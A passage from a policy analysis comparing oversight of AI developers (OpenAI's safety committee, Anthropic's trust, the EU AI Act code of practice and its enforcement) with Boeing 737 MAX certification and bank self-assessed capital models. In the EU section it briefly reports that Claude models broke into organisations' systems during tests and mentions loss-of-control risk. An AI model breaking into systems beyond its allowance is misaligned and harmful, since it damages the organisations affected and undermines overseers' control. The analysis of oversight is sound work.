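A company that wanted a compliant committee would be unlikely to choose Christiano. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated a 15 percent risk over the next three years of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but so far outsiders can verify very little of what his committee does.

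Financial interests could affect the committee's decisions. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that the director Adam D'Angelo holds shares in Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the memorandum. OpenAI listed D'Angelo as a member of the safety committee in 2024. The nonprofit also holds a warrant that will give it more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain expresses concern that the warrant will make the committee favour speed. Clause 8 may not prevent that, because the nonprofit would spend the money on its mission, so a director could honestly count it as a benefit to humanity.

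The committee's members are part-time, and the company they oversee employs thousands of people. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. At the trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, which the nonprofit does not have to do itself. But a committee without its own experts has to rely on the company's engineers to explain the company's tests. The nonprofit's board could use clause 13 to change this at any time, so if the committee is short of staff, that is the nonprofit's choice.

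The coalition's most serious doubt is about the scope of the veto, because every other question depends on it. A document that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024 defines the committee's authority, and the contract with the company defines its approval right. OpenAI has published neither. Kolter told the Associated Press, in the interview that Fortune carried, that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including chatbots that harm people's mental health. That is a broad reading, and outsiders cannot check it against the contract. The attorney general should have a copy, so enforcement is still possible, but the secrecy prevents employees and journalists from noticing a breach and telling him.

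OpenAI has answered these doubts only in part. It did not respond when CalMatters asked how it would protect the nonprofit's independence. When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it said that the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI and that the board is stronger with people who will challenge prevailing assumptions. The company can say more in the public report on its mission that the memorandum requires at least once a year, though the memorandum does not require the report to mention the committee. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so the first year ran until late October 2026. OpenAI had published no report by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain asked it to use the first one to disclose the committee's staff, the wording of its approval right and each occasion on which it had delayed a model.

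### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has always been a for-profit company, so no attorney general could use charity law to bargain over its structure. Its nearest equivalent to OpenAI's committee is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in the company but hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of its directors. The number they could elect was to grow over time to a majority of the board. Christiano was one of the first five trustees.

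The trustees are more independent of management than a committee whose members mostly sit on the company's board. But they have less direct power over a release, because they choose the people who make that decision. If they disagreed with the board about a particular model, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the model might be on sale before they finished. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy brings the trust closer to a veto by requiring the trustees to approve some of the company's Risk Reports, but the policy is voluntary and Anthropic can remove that rule.

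The two arrangements also differ in who can change them. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's investors cannot cancel the California memorandum, although two-thirds of the company's shareholders can remove up to a third of its directors in any 12-month period. OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive the listing.

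## The EU code of practice: rules drafted with the industry and enforced by the Commission

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust both belong to the companies whose models they review. The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), is a public authority that can make a developer take a model off the EU market. It gained that power on 2 August 2026 under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In practice, it judges most developers by a code that independent experts wrote after months of talks with those developers.

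### What the AI Act requires

Article 53 of the act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning a company that develops one and puts it on the EU market. The provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with "systemic risk". The provider must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, record and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware that holds it against cyberattack. A systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause widespread harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its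 training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The act is worded very generally, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that it is unclear what assessing and mitigating systemic risks means in practice. The code of practice is supposed to clarify this.

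### How the code turns duties into steps

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments and applies only to models with systemic risk. Its drafters expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies.

Each company that signs must first write a safety framework covering four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable and estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far.

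Under the code, the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, as it does in California. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the AI Act relies on self-regulation more heavily than earlier EU product law typically did and leaves providers significant discretion. But the code gives a developer less room to be vague than SB 53 does, because it requires measurable risk tiers, and a promise to "take appropriate measures" does not meet that requirement.

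The code also makes it harder for a developer to change its framework unnoticed. Each update must include a change log with reasons, and the developer must give the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these rules, an unredacted copy within five business days. The office can then compare the two versions itself, even if the log is incomplete.

Before a model goes on the market, the developer must carry out a full risk assessment, identifying the risks, analysing them, and deciding whether they are acceptable with a margin for error. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already judged safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. According to the code, evaluators should, where appropriate, get the version with the fewest safeguards, and 20 business days is enough for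 most evaluations.

The developer then sends the AI Office a Model Report, which must justify the decision to proceed and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report must include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test. Officials can use these samples to judge whether a test was any good, which is difficult from the company's own summary.

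The report is due only by the time the model goes on the market. The developer can send it up to 15 business days late if it has supplied a shorter interim report and the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith. Nobody at the AI Office has to read anything before release, so the code does not amount to licensing. The Commission reviews the developer's decision afterwards, with much better evidence than California gets.

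Deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. A developer has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. The duty applies throughout a model's life, so as worded, the five-day deadline covers an attack that a model carries out during a test. The Hugging Face break-in, which fell outside SB 53, would probably have qualified.

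OpenAI told the Commission about that break-in before announcing it, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Anthropic also told the Commission before disclosing on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. The newspaper describes both briefings as voluntary, so they do not show that the deadlines work.

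### Models that stay off the market

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The code partly supports this. Its definition of "use" includes a developer's use of its own model, and signatories promise not to continue developing or using a model unless they have found its risks acceptable. They must also run lighter tests at points they choose during development and protect unreleased weights from thieves, insiders and the model itself.

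However, the code ties Model Reports to the market, so it does not require one for a model that a developer keeps for its own researchers and never sells. Recital 97, in the act's introduction, goes further and says the duties should not apply to a developer's own model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that speeds up a company's research arguably fits that description.

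Some provisions narrow the gap. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the computing threshold, which can happen during training. A signatory must have its framework ready within four weeks of that notice. The Model Report on a released model must describe how the developer uses the model to build or test other models, and how its more advanced successors may differ.

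The code also defines a "model" to include its most advanced versions, even if they are not on sale. An assessment of the version customers use would therefore also cover a stronger, unreleased one. A developer could avoid this by treating the stronger version as a new model, and the code does not say exactly when a version becomes one.

### The drafting

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to lead the work, which started in the autumn of 2024. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office selected them for their expertise and independence, including the absence of financial interests. They published three drafts before the final version of 10 July 2025. About 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society took part.

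Participants had unequal access. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, reports that companies making general-purpose models attended dedicated workshops with the chairs. Fifteen of the invited companies, nearly half, were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The other 350 or so organisations went to large online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they wanted answered, but could not speak or post comments.

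Sources told the investigators that the organisers had promised to circulate minutes of the provider workshops but never did. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

The investigation also criticised the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. One of the consultancies, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while doing this work. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but may be politically problematic. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the two groups took their complaint about conflicts of interest to the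 European Ombudswoman in June 2025.

Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, and much of their evidence comes from anonymous participants. Still, the Commission's reply did not settle the charge, because it is hard to reconcile with workshops that only one kind of participant could attend. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said nobody had received "structural favouring" and all participants could engage "through the same channels".

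Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain gave the investigators a better defence of the process, which he said could be seen as a compromise because the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. The chairs also had good reason to question the companies' engineers in detail, since the code would have to work inside those companies. But neither point explains why the other participants could not see the minutes.

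The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chairs' closing statement on the safety chapter. The chairs wrote that they had used feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, but did not mention the workshops. They said they had faced "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", and called the result the best framework of its kind in the world.

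### What changed between drafts

Corporate Europe Observatory found the clearest sign of influence in the treatment of discrimination. The second draft, published in December 2024, listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess. Google and Microsoft, in identical wording, both asked for it to become optional. In the third draft, published in March 2025, the chairs moved it to a list of risks for possible consideration. It is not among the four compulsory risks in the final code, although signatories must take non-discrimination into account when they look for other risks.

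The third draft also softened the copyright chapter. It no longer required companies to check the copyright status of datasets they obtained from others, only to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

Two other changes are harder to interpret. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the performance indicators that would have measured compliance, but its drafters said they had sharpened the reporting commitments in exchange. The number of safety commitments also fell, from 16 in that draft to ten in the final code. The count alone is weak evidence of how demanding the code is, because a drafter can put two obligations under one heading.

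Providers objected to giving outside evaluators extensive access to their models and suggested relying on bug bounties and independent research instead. The final code still normally requires outside evaluation before release, with adequate access, time and computing power for the evaluators. This provision probably matters most for release decisions, because the evaluators' reports go to the AI Office with the Model Report.

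### Who signed

About 26 companies were among the first to sign, Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August. They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anthropic also signed. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the act's transparency and copyright duties, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

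Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code creates legal uncertainty and contains measures that go "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). The act still applies to Meta, and the refusal only means that the company cannot use the code to show that it complies.

Signing makes compliance easier to prove. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code. Other providers must report their own measures and are expected to explain how these satisfy the act, and they may face more requests for information and for access to their models. CSET describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", but according to the code, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory can withdraw at any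 time, and when the AI Office updates the code, each company chooses whether to sign the new version.

This gave the companies leverage during the drafting, because a voluntary code is of little use to the Commission if the main developers reject it. An unnamed civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies' signatures the code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources", so the drafters had to concede enough to get them. Meta's top lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its participation.

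### Whether this was capture

Researchers have studied industry influence over AI rules mostly by asking people about it or by comparing documents. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about AI policy in the United States. Fifteen identified agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, and 13 identified advocacy. The experts worried mainly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasizes some goals at the expense of others. The interviews are evidence of how influence works, but they record opinions and cannot establish that a company changed a particular rule.

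LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory later compared documents to study the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed to several digital laws, including the AI Act. Seven of the eight major changes they traced closely matched the positions of large technology companies and their lobby groups, according to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026). SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025.

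A proposal may match a lobbying position because the lobbying worked or because the Commission already wanted simpler rules. Counting matching proposals also leaves out the demands that failed. The adopted amendments delayed the act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still took effect on schedule.

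Carpenter and Moss's strict test for capture first requires a definite account of the public interest. This requirement is easier to meet in Europe than in the United States, because the AI Act provides a statute to measure the code against.

The change on discrimination comes closest to passing the test. The act counts harm to fundamental rights as a possible systemic risk, and the drafters took discrimination off the compulsory list, as two companies had asked. But the act also limits systemic risks to those specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker models can discriminate on a large scale. The drafters could have made the change based on the text alone, and that limit may be one of the legal constraints they mentioned. The lobby papers are good evidence of intent and action, but they don't establish that the change departed from the statute.

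The evidence of capture is weaker for the rules that bear most directly on release. The final code requires outside evaluation and unredacted reports on each model, which SB 53 does not, and most of its incident deadlines are shorter than California's usual 15 days. Meta's complaint that the code goes beyond the act also counts slightly against capture, though a company has reason to say this about any rule it dislikes. The record supports the narrower finding that the companies had better access than anyone else and probably won some concessions. By Carpenter and Moss's definitions, this would be weak capture at most, and the remedy would be to open the next revision to everyone on equal terms. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by mid-2027.

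### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's main powers over these models are in four articles of the act.

| Article | Power | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests to more than 30 companies |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself | None |
| 93 | Ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
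| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

Under Article 93 the Commission "requests" measures, but it can fine a provider that fails to comply under Article 101. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, or about 11 days' revenue, compared with 53 minutes' revenue for one violation of SB 53. An order to withdraw a model could cost far more because it would stop sales across the EU, but it could not bring back weights the developer had already published.

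The AI Office sent its first requests for information within weeks. Andreas Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so he may have seen the letters. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. Others went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

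The Commission has not named the companies it asked for information, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic in its headline. The Commission can fine a company that ignores a request or gives misleading answers, so it has a quicker way to get evidence than California's attorney general, who had to sue after receiving blog posts and redacted messages. Arab 48 reports that the Commission was still reviewing the replies as of 11 October. A request does not imply that a company has broken the law.

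Regnier made the Commission's strongest threat on 11 September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. He said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Using that power against an American company would bring political backlash. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.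 That period ends by early February 2027.

The Commission also needs people who can challenge a developer's account of its own model. In 2025 the chairs of the safety chapter asked it to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and to pay technical experts more than usual. The office added 38 people before enforcement began and now has a lead scientific adviser. It has also opened an anonymous channel for employees of AI companies, as the chairs had recommended, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Businesses that build on another company's model can file complaints under Article 89(2), which may reveal faults the developer has not reported.

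According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models and is discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI. Until the environments are ready, officials will probably have to test models on the developers' systems or rely on results that the developers supply.

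## Boeing and the banks: two industries in which firms assessed their own risk

Aviation and banking regulators relied on companies' own results long before the AI Office did, and they had more power than SB 53 gives California. An airline could not fly a new type of Boeing aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified it, and a German bank could not use its own risk model to set its capital until a supervisor had approved the model. Companies in both industries still understated risks, and the authorities approved what the companies showed them.

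### The case for delegated certification

The FAA has delegated some of its certification work for more than 50 years, and most aviation authorities do the same. Under the current programme, created in 2005, a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees to check designs against federal rules on the agency's behalf. The FAA then reviews the unit's work and issues the certificate. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA meant to delegate only low-risk or well-understood designs and to keep new and safety-critical ones for its own engineers.

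The FAA had good reasons for this arrangement. Boeing's engineers knew their aircraft better than any outsider could, and the agency did not have the staff to replace them. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 people, while about 1,500 Boeing employees worked on the agency's behalf. To do all the work itself, the FAA would have needed to hire hundreds of specialists, many of them probably from the manufacturers.

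The safety record was also excellent. Only one passenger died in an accident on a US airline between 2010 and 2018, when airlines were making more than 10 million flights a year. Delegation may have contributed little to this, because pilot training, engines and air traffic control also affect safety. But the record is evidence against the view that a manufacturer's employees can never certify its products safely. Even after two crashes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that with adequate FAA oversight the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety".

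### What the FAA knew about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was an update of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

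In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent. The House committee took these counts from a timeline by Department of Transportation OIG (2020), the department's Office of Inspector General.

Boeing had a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA made pilots of the previous 737 train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They warned in the minutes that calling it a new function could mean "a greater certification and training impact".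 An authorized representative, one of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, agreed with the plan.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he called the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that it told the FAA, its customers or the pilots who would fly the aircraft. At least four authorized representatives knew about the result, but none reported it, and no rule required them to.

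In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS, software it had designed for extreme manoeuvres, so that it could move the aircraft's stabilizer further at low speeds. MCAS could now also activate in normal flight. Hours after approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who gave permission did not know about the redesign. Boeing had also not submitted certification documents on the changes, according to AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

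In June 2016, after a test flight, an authorized representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and about MCAS working against the pilot. Boeing colleagues discounted the concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

Gates reports that FAA test pilots knew about the expansion of MCAS by the summer of 2016, and that Boeing had mentioned it in briefings to other FAA staff while playing down its significance. But the FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify which changes to an older aircraft were significant. Boeing did not identify MCAS as one of them, so FAA reviewers did not focus on it.

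The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. The plane crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause 15 more fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The two crashes killed 346 passengers and crew. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

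### Whether the FAA was captured

In its report on the 737 MAX accidents, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which the committee attributed to regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

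The best evidence of capture concerns other parts of the aircraft. FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing over the MAX's rudder cables and over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 43 percent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much. These findings meet part of Carpenter and Moss's strict test, because the agency's decisions favoured the company's interest over its own engineers' view of safety. They do not establish that the managers deliberately put Boeing's interest above the public's, since a manager can also overrule an engineer over an honest technical disagreement.

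Regulatory capture explains less about MCAS, because most FAA staff did not understand the system well enough to take Boeing's side on it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the agency had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and was too little involved to assess Boeing's proposals independently. An unbiased agency might have certified the same aircraft on the same evidence. It might also have asked more questions, and the House committee criticised the FAA for asking too few.

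The Department of Transportation OIG found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, so the process failed even though both parties carried it out. The joint review's explanation was that rules cannot anticipate every way complex systems interact, so an aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe.

Boeing paid its authorized representatives to assess its own work, which put them in a difficult position. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that representatives be able to talk to FAA engineers without fear of punishment. It also called for the FAA to have enough experienced engineers that staff shortages would not determine which tasks it delegated.

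Penalties had done little to change Boeing's conduct before the crashes. In 2015 the company settled 13 FAA enforcement investigations for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. Its gross profits exceeded $80 billion over roughly the period of the violations. After the crashes, regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months, and in January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

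### The 2020 reform

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Congress kept delegation but changed the conditions for it. A manufacturer must now give the FAA safety-critical information about its design, including details of any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA must approve each employee who joins a manufacturer's certification unit, and it cannot delegate the approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

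These changes address particular failures in the MCAS case. Boeing could no longer leave out a system like MCAS just because nobody had asked about it, and the FAA would have to examine the assumption about pilots' reaction times. Gates reports that the FAA also set up an office to protect authorized representatives from pressure by their supervisors, but expected to take almost five years to act on many of the inspector general's 14 recommendations.

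The reform still depends on evidence that manufacturers produce, and manufacturers sometimes influence outside testing too. Investigators for the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, working under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. The tests were part of returning the MAX to service, when the company and the agency were both under intense scrutiny.

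### How a bank's own estimate sets its capital

Bank supervisors delegated a narrower task than certification, letting banks supply a number that determines how much capital they must have. Capital is the funding a bank gets from its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Banks tend to want less of it than the public does, partly because governments may rescue them if they fail.

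Under the first Basel accord, a set of international standards for bank regulation, supervisors sorted loans into a few broad categories and required the same capital for everything in a category. A bank therefore had little reason to prefer a safe company to a risky one. The second accord, Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks choose a more precise method. For each borrower, the bank estimates the probability of default, the chance that the borrower will fail to repay within the next year. A formula set by regulators turns that estimate into a risk weight, and the weight determines the capital:

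required capital = amount lent × risk weight × 8 percent

The table applies the Basel II formula for loans to companies. It assumes that the loans have 2.5 years left to run and that the bank would lose 45 percent of the amount owed if a borrower defaulted.

| Bank's estimate of the probability of default | Risk weight | Capital required for €100 million of loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 percent | 92 percent | €7.4 million |
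| 0.50 percent | 70 percent | €5.6 million |
| 0.25 percent | 49 percent | €4.0 million |

If the true probability of default is 1 percent and the bank reports 0.5 percent, it needs a quarter less capital for the same loans. Halving the estimate again, to 0.25 percent, cuts the remaining requirement by almost 30 percent, so underestimating risk saves proportionally more capital on safer loans. A supervisor cannot easily catch the error on any single loan, because a company will probably repay whether its chance of default is 1 percent or 0.5 percent.

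### What banks did with the discretion

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, measured the effect with German loan records. Only the largest banks adopted the new method, and they moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. So for several years, one bank's loan to a company could be under the new method while another bank's loan to the same company was not yet. Both banks estimated the probability that the company would default within a year, but only the first bank's estimate affected how much capital it had to hold.

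For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of the probability of default were 22 to 29 percent lower when they affected capital than when they did not. At the median probability of default, 0.38 percent, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. The loans under the new method were no safer, since losses on them were similar or higher. Banks also charged similar or higher interest on them, which suggests that they knew the risk was not lower. Behn and colleagues calculated that if regulators had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion, or 76 percent, more capital for these loans.

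The gap is hard to explain as a failure to predict the financial crisis, which began just after the new rules arrived. A downturn would have raised the risk of the same company equally for both banks, and the gap lasted until the data ended in 2012, well into the recovery. The gap was also wider for banks that gained more from a low estimate, such as those short of capital. It was wider again under an advanced version of the method, in which banks also estimated how much they would lose after a default.

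The bias could have arisen without anyone lying. When a bank moved an existing loan to the new method, its estimate for that borrower did not change significantly. The bias was worst in loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. A bank that favours borrowers whose risk its model underestimates will understate its own risk, even if nobody alters a number. Behn and colleagues concede that other interpretations are possible and that they did not weigh the harm against possible benefits, such as the extra lending. Banks that adopted the method increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to the others.

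Matthew Plosser and João Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found a similar pattern in the United States in 2014. They compared banks' estimates of the same borrower's risk in syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. Across a portfolio, the differences in the probability of default reached one percentage point, enough to improve a typical portfolio's ratio of capital to risk-weighted loans by up to a third. The estimates of banks with little capital also explained the interest rates on their loans less well. Because the two studies used different countries and different comparisons, the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of the German data.

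These results matter for Braithwaite's proposal that a public authority should ratify a company's rules before enforcing them. Bank supervisors did ratify the models, approving each one only when satisfied that it was reliable. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, which they constantly recalibrated. Supervisors could judge a method before a bank used it, but it was much harder to tell afterwards whether the bank was estimating its risk honestly.

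### The output floor

In December 2017 the Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes the Basel standards, agreed on the output floor, a limit to what banks could gain from using their own models. A bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models and once with the regulators' standard weights. If the first total is less than 72.5 percent of the second, the bank must use 72.5 percent of the second.

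Suppose the bank in the table has only these loans and their standard weight is 100 percent. Without the floor, a bank whose true risk is 1 percent could reduce its required capital from €7.4 million to €4.0 million by reporting 0.25 percent. With the floor, it would still need €5.8 million. The bank can still gain from understating its risk, but less than half as much. Supervisors do not have to prove that the estimate was wrong or that anyone meant to mislead them for the floor to apply.

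The floor also constrains honest banks. A bank whose loans really do have a 0.25 percent risk must hold the same €5.8 million, and it would need no more if it switched to somewhat riskier borrowers. That partly restores the problem that Basel II was supposed to solve. Governments have been cautious about imposing the floor. The EU began at 50 percent in January 2025 and will not reach 72.5 percent until 2030.

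*Model-Based Capital Regulation*, a later review by Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), favours simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets regardless of their risk. It also finds that banks have less discretion when they are more distant from their supervisors, and that national regulators weigh stability against the competitiveness of their own banks.

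### When self-written plans worked

Some rules that leave the details to companies have improved their conduct. In the 1990s, 14 American states required manufacturing plants to review how they used toxic chemicals and to write plans for reducing the risk. The states did not tell plants which methods to use or limit what they could release. Lawyers call this management-based regulation, and SB 53's requirement to write a safety framework is similar.

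The economist Lori Bennear tested the effect in a 2007 article, using records from about 31,000 plants across the country. She compared changes in plants that had to write plans with changes in plants in other states. Plants under the planning laws cut their toxic releases more and were more likely to change their processes to produce less pollution. The effect lasted for about six years after a state adopted its law and then disappeared.

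This is good evidence that a company can learn something useful from having to examine its own operations, even if no official approves its plan. But the pollution data came from the plants' own reports to a federal inventory, so some of the improvement could be a change in reporting. The states that adopted these laws may also have differed from the others in ways that are hard to measure. And preventing pollution can save a plant money on materials and waste disposal, whereas Boeing and the banks profited from a low estimate of risk.

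The six-year limit has at least two plausible explanations. Plants may have run out of cheap improvements, in which case the law had served its purpose, or managers may have started to treat the plan as paperwork. If the second explanation is right, a legislature would need to strengthen the law over time, which is an argument for taking SB 53's yearly review seriously.

### What carries over to AI developers

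The MAX case shows the limits of licensing. The FAA could have refused a certificate but approved a dangerous aircraft because it lacked the information that would have justified refusing. An AI regulator with a veto would face the same difficulty if developers could choose which test results to submit.

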